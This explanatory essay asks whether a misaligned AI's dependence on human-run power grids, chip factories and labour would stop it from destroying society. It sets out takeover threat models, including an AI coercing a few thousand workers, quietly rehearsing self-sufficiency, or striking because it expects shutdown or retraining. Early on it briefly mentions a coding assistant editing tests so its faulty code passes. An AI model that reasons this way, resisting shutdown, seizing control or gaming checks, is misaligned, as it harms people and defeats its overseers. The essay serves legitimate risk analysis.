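# Misaligned AI that damages the infrastructure it depends on: miscalculation, short horizons and erratic behaviour

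## Why might dependence on people hold a misaligned AI back?

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers and users intend. Engineers train a modern AI system by automatically adjusting it over a huge number of examples and trials until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. The system may still do something unwanted in a situation that the training did not cover. Many such conflicts are small. For example, a coding assistant may edit a test so that its faulty program passes.

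Grace and Young (2024) begin one of the arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* with the prediction that people will build AI "agents", systems that pursue goals on their own. People already lose games to the best AI systems, and Grace and Young ask whether people would also lose a larger conflict with systems that were as skilled in the real world.

An agent of this kind has a reason to seek power whatever its goal. Money, computers and energy help with almost any project, and an agent cannot finish its project if someone switches it off. Writers on AI risk use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two reasons why such an agent might kill people. It could use the resources of the living world, including people, for its own ends. And people who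 have just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might become a rival.

*AI Survival Stories* (2026), a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, reduces the case for extinction to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. The dependence argument challenges the second premise. Its defenders accept, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI might become both powerful and hostile. They reply that destroying human society would also destroy the AI, but only while it still needs people to keep it running.

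### What an AI system needs in order to run

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, made this argument in a 2023 post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI is short for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.) He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". Heninger argues that killing everyone would not by itself mean the AI had won, because both sides of a conflict can lose.

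Heninger's reason is that AI software depends on physical equipment that people run and replace. The software runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that draw electricity from an outside grid. People operate the power plants on that grid. The system has many parts that can break, and other people make the replacements. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the computing for AI, and Heninger estimates that they last about five to seven years. After that, someone has to make new ones.

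New GPUs are hard to make because the most advanced ones come out of one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few key firms in different parts of the world. Much of what their engineers know is not written down. They learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. An AI that killed everyone would therefore lose much of this knowledge and could not recover it from written records.

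Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, offers a thought experiment that shows how much this unwritten skill might matter. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, he imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, even though it would still have hands, schools and a working economy. Thousands of people in Taiwan, he says, know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

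Cotra gives two answers, both about future AI systems. Companies may already have trained them on that knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Or the systems may become so good at learning that they could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Learning this way would take time, during which the existing machines would keep wearing out.

An AI depends on more than chips and electricity. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, also lists mining, global shipping, the trade in precious metals, the construction of data centres, the laying of internet cables and the logistics that connect them. It compares AI's dependence on people to people's dependence on oxygen-producing plants. Lee gives the examples of workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic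 cable or crawl under buildings to connect it. A robot might do 99% of such a job and still need a person on the spot for the rest, and if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

These supports would not all fail at the same time. A coal plant stops when nobody delivers coal, while a solar panel can keep producing power with nobody near it. Existing chips would last for years, and longer if the AI had a stock of unused ones. Heninger gives no timetable beyond the chips' lifetime. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post wrote that a power-seeking AI obviously needs people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many more. The reader thought the answer depends on what a clever system could do to get around each obstacle, and complained that Heninger had made no effort to look at the problem from the AI's side.

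That is a fair criticism of a short post, but a weaker form of the central claim still stands. AI Impacts (2023) wrote in its April to June newsletter that AI systems are at present too reliant on infrastructure that people support "to easily cause human extinction without putting the AI system at risk". This claim is limited to current systems, and it does not rule out that they could cause extinction with difficulty.

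### When the need would end

This argument stops applying once AI systems can sustain themselves without people. Cotra (2026) defines this condition in *Self-sufficient AI*, a 5 January post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She considers a population of AI systems along with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after all humans suddenly died.

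Staying switched on is the smaller part of this. The AIs would have to operate robots that maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings around the chips. To make more copies they could at first shrink their own software so that more of it fitted on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those savings to run out. From then on they would have to:

- mine high-purity quartz and turn it into silicon wafers
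- etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light
- put up new buildings for the chips and new power sources to run them

They would also have to find substitutes as materials ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps guard against geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids.

Cotra writes that AI systems "clearly don't possess" these capabilities, and none has become self-sufficient since she wrote that. Robots are one obstacle. She and Lee agree that manufacturers already make humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but that they are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main weakness is their control software. Lee emphasizes the hardware more. He points out that the human hand has far more touch sensors and finer control, and that a robot that returns to the factory every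 week with a worn elbow motor cannot keep an economy going. Their estimates of when AI will become self-sufficient differ by decades.

Cotra's definition requires more than ability. If an AI could in principle run every power plant and chip factory, but people still did that work and then all died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution. She also describes a possible route that needs few robots, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Someone who thinks that route is easy will be less reassured by an AI's dependence on mines and factories. Lee does not rule the route out, but he thinks it could take decades.

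### Could the AI prepare first, or make people do the work?

Heninger grants that a capable enough AI could potentially work out on its own how to run power stations and make chips, but he questions how it could be confident of this beforehand. It would have to try each step in the real world, and if it killed everyone before doing so, it would be gambling its whole future on skills it had never used. Better robots would reduce the risk without removing it, since most people have fully capable hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

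Shortly before, Heninger had made a more general argument that intelligence does not eliminate uncertainty. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), he calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. The calculation does not carry over directly to a chip factory, where engineers work hard to stop small errors from growing, but it gives some reason to distrust an untested plan for running the world's industry.

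The AI could first test whether it can manage without people, but Heninger argues that people would be much more likely to notice. It may be very hard to find out whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to find out whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid, because these activities are large and physical. People might even request such a test themselves, for example by asking the AI to design spacecraft that build copies of themselves, which Heninger regards as an obviously dangerous request.

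This reply is weaker than it looks, because people might mistake the practice for ordinary business. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and the firms that equip them to race to automate their own work as soon as AI systems can do it, since that would be faster and cheaper. An AI would then practise openly, on its owners' orders. Lee is less sure that the pressure to automate is so strong. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that the remaining staff make repairs and provide knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Replacing them would save salaries, but he doubts that the factories would run much faster. If he is right, it would take longer before an AI could take over a chip factory without standing out.

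Waiting also carries a risk for the AI that Heninger does not consider. The longer it waits, the more time people have to build the rival that *But why would the AI kill us?* describes, or to discover what the first AI is doing and stop it. An AI would have to weigh that risk against the risk of acting too soon.

The AI's remaining option is to keep some people alive and make them work. It might enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned their skills. Heninger answers that this would be significantly harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone relevant, and they are spread across the world. Cotra takes the possibility more seriously. She thinks AIs could reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building the necessary infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

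In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an AI would need. Cotra describes workers with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces while the AI, which has all the knowledge, tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this would become possible well before robots could do everything. Cotra thinks a few thousand people could plausibly be enough alongside millions of machines. Lee first suggests tens of millions, then declines to settle on a figure, because the jobs that need a person are scattered over the whole economy. He also hopes that nobody would put up with such an arrangement. If Cotra's number is closer to correct, Heninger's answer is much weaker, since an AI with the knowledge would need only a modest number of obedient workers.

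This possibility also limits what the dependence argument could establish, even if every step held. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge.

Within those limits, this is a good argument about consequences. An AI that destroyed human society today would soon or eventually lose its power, spare parts and chips, and would fail at any of its goals that required it to keep running. Heninger calls the gamble unacceptable, and Richards and colleagues suppose that a superintelligence would recognise its dependence and act accordingly. But facts about grids and chip factories cannot settle whether an AI would foresee this outcome, care about it and hold back. An AI that wrongly believed it could keep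 the power on would see no danger to itself in getting rid of the people who do that now.

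## What must be true of an AI for dependence to restrain it?

In what follows, to strike means to do something that destroys human society, or enough of it that people can no longer keep the machines running. For dependence to be a reliable restraint on striking, five things have to be true:

- an AI's goals still need the infrastructure after the strike
- it foresees that the strike would ruin the infrastructure
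- it judges its chance of managing without people well enough to choose correctly
- its acts follow its judgement
- all of this holds for every AI system able to do the damage

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a similar list in the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, but his covers what must be true before an AI seeks power that its developers never meant it to have. The AI must make plans and act on them, understand the world well enough to see how power would help, and care about results far enough ahead to have time to use that power. Its options must also make seeking power the rational choice overall.

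Much of this overlaps with the five conditions. An AI with no foresight or patience would struggle to attack anyone. The difficult cases for the dependence argument are AIs that are capable enough to do the damage but fail one of the conditions.

### Goals, foresight and follow-through

In his post for AI Impacts, Heninger considers the objection that an AI might not care if it doomed itself. He replies that the scenario he is disputing assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it must survive to pursue. He grants that his argument would not apply to an AI without such goals. But there would then be less reason to expect that AI to seize resources and kill everyone.

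That is a fair reply to the scenario where an AI kills people as a step towards something else, but it does not cover an AI whose goal would still be met if everyone were dead and the AI had stopped running. Suppose someone instructs an AI to ensure that a particular virus never escapes from any laboratory. A world with no laboratories meets that goal, even after the AI's hardware fails. Heninger does mention that some people kill others and then themselves, which he sees as a lesser problem but one worth considering.

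An AI's time horizon matters as well as its goal. Carlsmith notes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have no time to profit from hacking into extra computers. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about an unlimited future, but he expects people to want help with tasks such as growing a company over five years. A five-year horizon might be long enough to make a strike tempting but too short for worn-out chips to matter, if chips last the five to seven years that Heninger estimates. The AI would still need electricity during those five years.

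An AI could damage infrastructure it depends on without any hostile plan, because it failed to foresee the effects of its actions. An AI that took over the control computers of several electricity companies just to run its own software could black out a region without having considered the grid. An AI that did consider the grid might still overlook a mine or shipping route it also depends on. Carlsmith notes that an AI's search for plans can miss options it would have liked. The search could also miss consequences.

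Even an AI that judges correctly has to stick to its judgement. Carlsmith calls this "execution coherence", meaning that the AI behaves consistently enough to carry out the plan it has chosen. He lists it as something a dangerous AI needs, but a restrained AI needs it too, because it could strike at any moment and has to keep choosing to wait. If an AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of acting against its own correct judgement, the chance that it would do so at least once in ten years would be about 11%.

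Finally, if one AI system could do the damage alone, dependence must restrain every such system, including the faulty ones. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, complains that writers on AI risk focus almost entirely on the best future AI and neglect the mediocre and buggy systems that come before it. titotal sees some hope in these earlier systems, because a faulty AI might attack too early, fail, and give people a warning shot (a failed or limited harmful act that alerts people to the danger).

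### How wrong would the AI have to be?

In an example with invented numbers, an AI can strike now or wait. Striking is worth 100 to it if it can then manage without people, and 0 if it cannot. Waiting is worth 30. The AI values striking at 100 times its estimate of its chance of managing alone, so it strikes if that estimate is above 0.30.

Suppose a successful strike is worth 100 to an AI, a failed strike is worth 0, and waiting is worth 30. If the true chance of success is 0.05, striking is worth 5 on average, so an AI that knows this waits. An AI that puts the chance at 0.35 expects 35 from striking, so it strikes and gives up 30 for an average of 5. This is a miscalculation, an act that defeats the AI's own goals because the AI misjudged the consequences or its own abilities. The error here is overconfidence, which means overestimating one's chance of success.

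Many errors would do no harm. An AI that puts its chance of success at 0.25 is wrong by a factor of five, and it still waits. It would strike only if its estimate were above a threshold, which is lower when waiting looks less attractive. If waiting were worth 10, an estimate of 0.11 would be enough, whereas at 80 only an extremely overconfident AI would strike. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI systems make errors of a given size, but the same error is more dangerous in an AI that expects little from life among people.

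The example leaves out how much the AI dislikes failing and how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, both of which are in Carlsmith's framework. Suppose the AI counts failure as a loss of 50 instead of 0. It then strikes only if it estimates its chance of success at above about 0.53, so the AI with the estimate of 0.35 does not strike. Developers might be able to instil a dislike of this kind, a form of what Carlsmith calls motivation control. They could also make a strike harder or less rewarding, which he calls option control.

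Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, explicitly assumes that the AI chooses rationally and that its estimate of its chances is "at least decently well-calibrated", meaning roughly in line with its true success rate. He notes that these assumptions could be relaxed. His main point is that classic arguments for AI takeover depend heavily on the AI being able to win very easily. If the AI is not sure to win, it has to weigh how bad failure would be, and takeover becomes a less obvious choice.

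This strengthens the optimists' case, but it depends on the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. An AI that wrongly thinks it is certain to succeed gives failure no weight, so its dislike of failure cannot restrain it.

### Striking without a mistake

An AI might make a self-destructive strike without miscalculating. It might be indifferent to its own survival, so that in the example it values a strike at 100 whether or not it can manage afterwards. It might also strike as a reasoned gamble. Suppose it expects its developers to delete it next week and therefore values waiting at 2. If it correctly estimates its chance of managing after a strike at 0.05, the strike has an expected value of 5, so striking is the better choice by its own standards even though it will probably die.

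How to prevent the strike depends on why the AI would carry it out. Accurate information about power grids and chip factories would stop an AI that was about to miscalculate, but not an indifferent one. An AI that is knowingly gambling already has that information, so people would have to improve its prospects under human control or reduce its chance of success.

Myopia, which means giving little or no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon, is a partial kind of indifference. A second illustration shows how it works. Striking yields 10 a month for three months, while the machines still run, and then nothing. Waiting yields 1 a month for ever. The AI uses a monthly discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of a reward for each month of delay. A reward of 1 two months away is worth *d*² to it today. The two options are then worth:

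- strike: 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² = 10(1 − *d*³)/(1 − *d*)
- wait: 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*)

The AI strikes when 10(1 − *d*³) is greater than 1, which happens when *d* is below about 0.965. Suppose two AIs both know exactly when the machines will stop, but one has *d* = 0.9 and the other has *d* = 0.99. For the first, striking is worth 27.1 and waiting 10, so it strikes. For the second, striking is worth 29.7 and waiting 100, so it waits.

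An AI at the threshold of *d* = 0.965 per month still values a reward a year away at about two-thirds of the same reward today. In this example, a moderately short horizon would therefore be enough to keep dependence from restraining an AI. Why training might produce short horizons is a separate question.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives a similar threshold. In its model, an AI is so strong that nobody can punish it or escape from it. The AI can seize everything that people produce, after which they will produce less, or it can take a regular share, like a tax. Let *S* be the first haul, *T* the regular tax, and *s* the smaller amount left to seize in each later period. The AI prefers to tax when its discount factor is at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*). If it could seize 10 once and nothing afterwards, or tax 1 in every period, the threshold would be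 0.9. A strike in the second illustration would have the same threshold if its spoils lasted one month instead of three.

Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because an AI that can be backed up has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But an AI's goals come from training, and they may give little weight to the future however long the AI could exist. He is more convincing when he warns that training AI systems to be short-sighted, which some writers propose as a safety measure, could backfire by making a powerful system grab what it can.

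Impatience can also make an AI less likely to attack. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that receives a reward of 1 in each time step for as long as it runs. In each step, people shut it down with probability *p*. The AI can instead attack, in which case it loses *C* and the reward for one step, then runs for ever. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk of shutdown in every step, attacking is worth 1 even if *C* is 0, while staying is worth 1.33, so the AI does not attack. Saklakov concludes that short-sighted agents are less of a worry.

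The two results are consistent because they assume different timing. In Saklakov's model, the AI's losses come before its gains, so impatience holds it back. In the second illustration, the gains come first. Conquering the world looks more like the first case, while taking over a power company's computers to finish today's task looks more like the second.

### When waiting is the risky choice

Saklakov's model is more useful on the reasoned gamble. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no risk of shutdown, staying is worth 100 and a free attack is worth 99, so the AI has no reason to attack. A 1% risk of shutdown in each step lowers the value of staying to about 50, and the AI would then give up as much as 48.75 to attack. A small but lasting threat from people thus gives the AI a reason to attack, even though it misjudges nothing.

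Saklakov's model assumes that an attack always succeeds and that the AI then runs forever without people, so it leaves out the dependence that matters here. His formulas can easily include it if we assume that the machines stop a fixed number of steps after the attack. With the same discount factor and the same 1% risk, an attack that causes the AI no other loss is still the better choice if the machines would last at least 71 steps. An AI that doesn't attack would last about 100 steps on average before people shut it down. So an AI could meet all five conditions, know for certain that it would die without people, and still attack them. Dependence restrains it only if it values its future with people more than whatever time the machines have left.

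An AI might expect to lose its chance even if nobody threatens it. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists other reasons. Further training might replace the AI's goal with a different one, or its developers might abandon the model because a better one has appeared or the board has fired the chief executive. The AI would therefore compare how fast its goal is likely to decay with how fast its chances are improving. Suppose a year's wait would raise its chance of managing alone from 0.05 to 0.10, but it sees a 60% risk of losing its goal during that year. Its chance of keeping its goal and managing alone would then be 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 if it waits, against 0.05 if it strikes now.

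The post concludes that if waiting is so risky, the first AI to attempt a takeover might be much less capable than people usually imagine, and might have many of the weaknesses of present models. People would then have a better chance of beating it. But this weakens the dependence argument, because such an AI would also be less likely to have learned to run a power grid.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether such an AI would weigh these things sensibly. One guessed that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally overall. Another replied that an AI might understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future selves, because its training had not selected for reasoning well about them. It seems plausible to me that an AI might assess itself badly for the same reason, though neither reader offered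 evidence. A third objected that an AI has more than two choices, since it could admit that its values differ from people's and pursue them without violence. The better that option is, this reader argued, the less attractive a gamble becomes.

An AI that waits may still want to stop depending on people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might rationally try to end that dependence, so that nobody could switch it off. While it was too weak to do so, it might make a deal with people that benefited both sides, but the deal would probably last only until the AI could take over. In the first illustration, then, part of the 30 that the AI gets from waiting may be the chance to strike later with better odds.

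### A hundred systems instead of one

The third illustration involves 100 AIs rather than one, each able to do the damage alone. They face the choice in the first illustration, with a true chance of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.30. Their estimates of that chance are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An AI strikes if its estimate is at least 2.5 standard deviations too high, which has a probability of about 0.6%. The chance that at least one of the 100 strikes is 1 − 0.9938^100, or about 46%.

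The bell curve is a simplification, since it allows some estimates below zero, which no probability can be, but systems with those estimates would wait anyway. The result depends much more on the spread. If the standard deviation were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the chance that at least one system struck would fall to about 3 in 100,000. The result also depends on the number of judgements, so a single system that made 100 independent estimates would run the same 46% risk.

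*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this pattern among people. Several agents can each take some step alone, and each acts if it thinks the step worthwhile. If the step is harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one of *N* agents takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome rather than the average one. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many others could have done. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

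Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that all the agents want what is best for everyone, which would not be true of AI systems with different goals. The arithmetic holds without that assumption, but the remedies rely on it. The paper compares the curse to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so a sensible bidder bids less. In the same way, an agent can ask how far to trust its own estimate if every other agent has considered the same step and declined to take it. In one version of the model, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever the step looks better than neutral, but with four agents, each should act only if the step looks better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the error in its estimate.

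*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, proves that rational agents with a shared aim would not simply act on their own impressions. In its example, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and someone with a favourable impression should go ahead only about 15% of the time. Mistakes still happen, and the post shows that a majority vote would reduce them much faster.

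An AI with an estimate of 0.35 could reason that, if 99 other systems could have struck and none has, its own estimate is probably too high. But it would have to know that the others existed, that they had considered striking, and why they held back, since a system with different goals might have no interest in striking however good its chances. It would also have to doubt its own judgement, which an overconfident system may be poor at. Systems that shared their estimates honestly would do better still, because the average of 100 independent estimates would usually fall within about 0.01 or 0.02 of the true 0.05, and none of the systems would strike.

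### When copies make the same mistake

The weakest assumption in the third illustration is that the systems' errors are independent. Companies run many copies of one model, and copies with the same training are likely to make similar errors. Suppose instead that part of each system's error is common to all 100 and the rest is its own, while the overall spread stays the same. The table shows the results for three levels of correlation, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical errors.

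| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one system strikes | Average number that strike, if any do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 100 |

Correlated errors among AI systems make a strike on the infrastructure less likely, because 100 identical systems in effect make one judgment rather than 100. But when a strike comes, more systems join it. Correlated errors are therefore safer than independent ones if a single system can do the damage, and more dangerous if the damage takes many systems acting together. They also make it less useful for systems to check their judgments against one another, since copies that share an error will confirm it.

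Experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, suggest that even models from different companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

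*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions, and one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

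Picking the wrong answer in a quiz is very different from misjudging one's chance of running the world's industry, but these results make it hard to treat the judgments of rival companies' models as fully independent.

Shared errors are worst when they push every estimate in the same direction. In the third illustration, the estimates centred on the true chance, 0.05. Suppose something common to the training of all 100 systems raised that centre to 0.15, and their remaining errors were independent. Each system would then strike with a probability of about 6.7%, and the chance of at least one strike would be 99.9%. Systems that pooled their estimates would still hold back, because 0.15 is well below the threshold of 0.30. If the shared error were greater than 0.25, the pooled estimate would be above the threshold, and pooling would lead all of them to strike.

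## Could an AI overrate its ability to survive without people?

An AI judging whether it could survive without people would face a question on which well-informed people disagree by decades. In a conversation for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

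Lee reasons from machines that worked well years ago and are still uncommon. Six years before the conversation, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches at George Mason University. They seemed to work, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, reliability and thin profits. He says Waymo's driverless cars handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long they would take to reach 99.99%. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

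Cotra assumes in her forecast that companies will automate physical work and software work at the same time, while AI systems become much more intelligent in general. She expects robots to gain skills the way language models did, with many abilities arriving at about the same time because the training was so broad. In Planned Obsolescence she doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. Lee's examples come from businesses that sell to the public, so they may be a poor guide to an industry eager to automate itself, but his point about repairs would also apply to a robot in a chip factory.

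Some of this disagreement exists because nobody has counted the people AI depends on. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee accepts the guess. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, from mines to power plants, and work out how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". An AI planning a strike would need to make that map itself. Cotra also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient, because people will still be doing a few jobs and it will be unclear how replaceable they are. An AI could most easily misjudge its position during that period.

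### Could a few robots rebuild industry?

A second dispute is about what an AI could do with the machines people left behind. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends the view that a small team could suddenly build a superintelligence that needs very little computing power. A reader commented that such an AI would still depend on human industry, and Byrnes and the reader argued about how long it would last without people.

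Byrnes imagined that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, which runs on a chip wired to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots can start another copy of the AI each time they salvage a chip and panel, and they can build more robots from scrap. Byrnes says that solar cells work for 30 years and that GPUs reportedly last for decades, much longer than Heninger's five to seven years, and he expects the AI to keep its chips clean and very cool. It could find usable GPUs in every house on the street and many more in data centres. He notes that students have built crude remote-controlled robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

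Byrnes grants that the AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but argues that it would have no deadline and could use simpler methods than people do. Chip companies choose their machines to keep costs down at a huge scale. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far too slow to be profitable, but Byrnes says they are far easier to build than the most advanced machines in use today. An AI without competitors could fill warehouses with them and wait for the chips.

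The reader expected nearly the opposite: the power grid would collapse within days, the generators would break within weeks or months, and chips and robots would wear out just as quickly without an industry to maintain and replace them. The reader supported the claim about the grid with links to two Reddit comments, one from a forum on surviving zombies. The reader also thought that if an AI destroyed modern civilisation before automating it, recovery might take 300 to 3,000 years or more, because the easily reached resources would be gone and the AI would have few chips left to think with.

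Byrnes then pointed out that he had put solar panels in the story so that the AI would not need a grid. The reader had missed this, and conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Both had thought about the subject at length, yet they reached opposite conclusions partly because of this oversight. An AI working through the same question could make a similar mistake.

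They also disagreed about how much hardware the AI would need. Byrnes guesses that an AI with human-level abilities, built on a design closer to the brain than today's language models, could run on about one consumer gaming GPU. The reader expected the first AI powerful enough to remake society to need much more. An AI that fits on one chip can spread from house to house, while one that needs a data centre has to keep a large building powered and cooled from the first day. An AI could probably work out its hardware needs quite easily, but it would have much more trouble knowing how well its robots could copy themselves.

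Another commenter, discussing the same idea, suspected that each generation of salvaged robots would be less precise and less reliable than the one before, so the process would never get going. Some invented numbers illustrate how sensitive the outcome is to the number of robots each one builds. If each robot builds an average of 1.1 working robots before it breaks, two robots become about 235 after 50 generations. If the average is 0.9, the robots die out. If the average starts at 1.1 but each generation is 1% worse at building than the last, it falls below 1 after ten generations, and the population then shrinks. An AI that estimated the average at 1.1 when it was really 0.9 would be destroyed by an error of less than a quarter.

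### Why the estimate would be hard to correct

People usually learn how good their judgement is by comparing it with results. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a few hundred days can check whether it rained on about 70% of them. An AI that estimated its chance of surviving without people would get only one result, and if the estimate were too high, the AI might not be running afterwards to learn from it.

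Rehearsing would help an AI judge whether it could survive without people, but Heninger argues that people would probably notice a full rehearsal. Planned Obsolescence similarly suggests that people could watch for the steps towards self-sufficiency that an AI would have to take if it tried to take over soon. If an AI practised only the jobs its owners had asked it to automate, people would still be supplying everything else.

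An AI that practises the parts separately could still overrate its chance of doing them all. Suppose survival requires 20 difficult, independent jobs, and the AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each one. Its chance of succeeding at all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it believes its chance on each job is 95%, it will estimate about 36%, which is enough to make it strike in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.30. An error of five percentage points on each job would be hard to detect in a few trials, but it roughly triples the overall estimate.

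This example assumes the AI gets one attempt at each job. Byrnes's AI could retry as often as it liked, which would greatly improve its prospects. But an AI cannot retry a job if failure cuts off the power it runs on. It would need to know which jobs these are, and it could easily get that wrong too.

### Language models that bid for work

Nobody has tested whether a language model can correctly predict if it could run the world's industry, but researchers have asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks, where success can be checked automatically.

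*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments. In the first, Llama models from Meta, GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that failing after a prediction of success would lead to "a very costly mistake". Each model also attempted the tasks separately, and every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved.

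Most of the models still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. This ability, called discrimination, is different from giving estimates that are right on average. A model that gives 90% to every task it will solve and 80% to every task it will fail has perfect discrimination but is still badly overconfident. A common score for discrimination is the probability that a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

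In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row. Each offer was a programming task that paid $1 for a correct answer and cost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could do. On average, a model that accepted everything would break even, and one that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. After each job, the model learned whether it had succeeded. The researchers also told it in the instructions that if it had accepted a job and failed, it had been overconfident and should be more careful.

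Even so, all the models went on predicting success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its choices, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions only a little but became much choosier, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the time. Its profits rose, mainly because it took on fewer tasks. It had not become much better at telling which ones it could do.

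Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices closely fitted their stated predictions. Each model behaved as if it had a cut-off, accepting work when its estimate was above it and declining when it was below. The models reasoned sensibly from their estimates, but decided poorly because the estimates were too high. In the example of an AI that strikes when its estimate is above 0.30, the same error occurs on a much larger scale.

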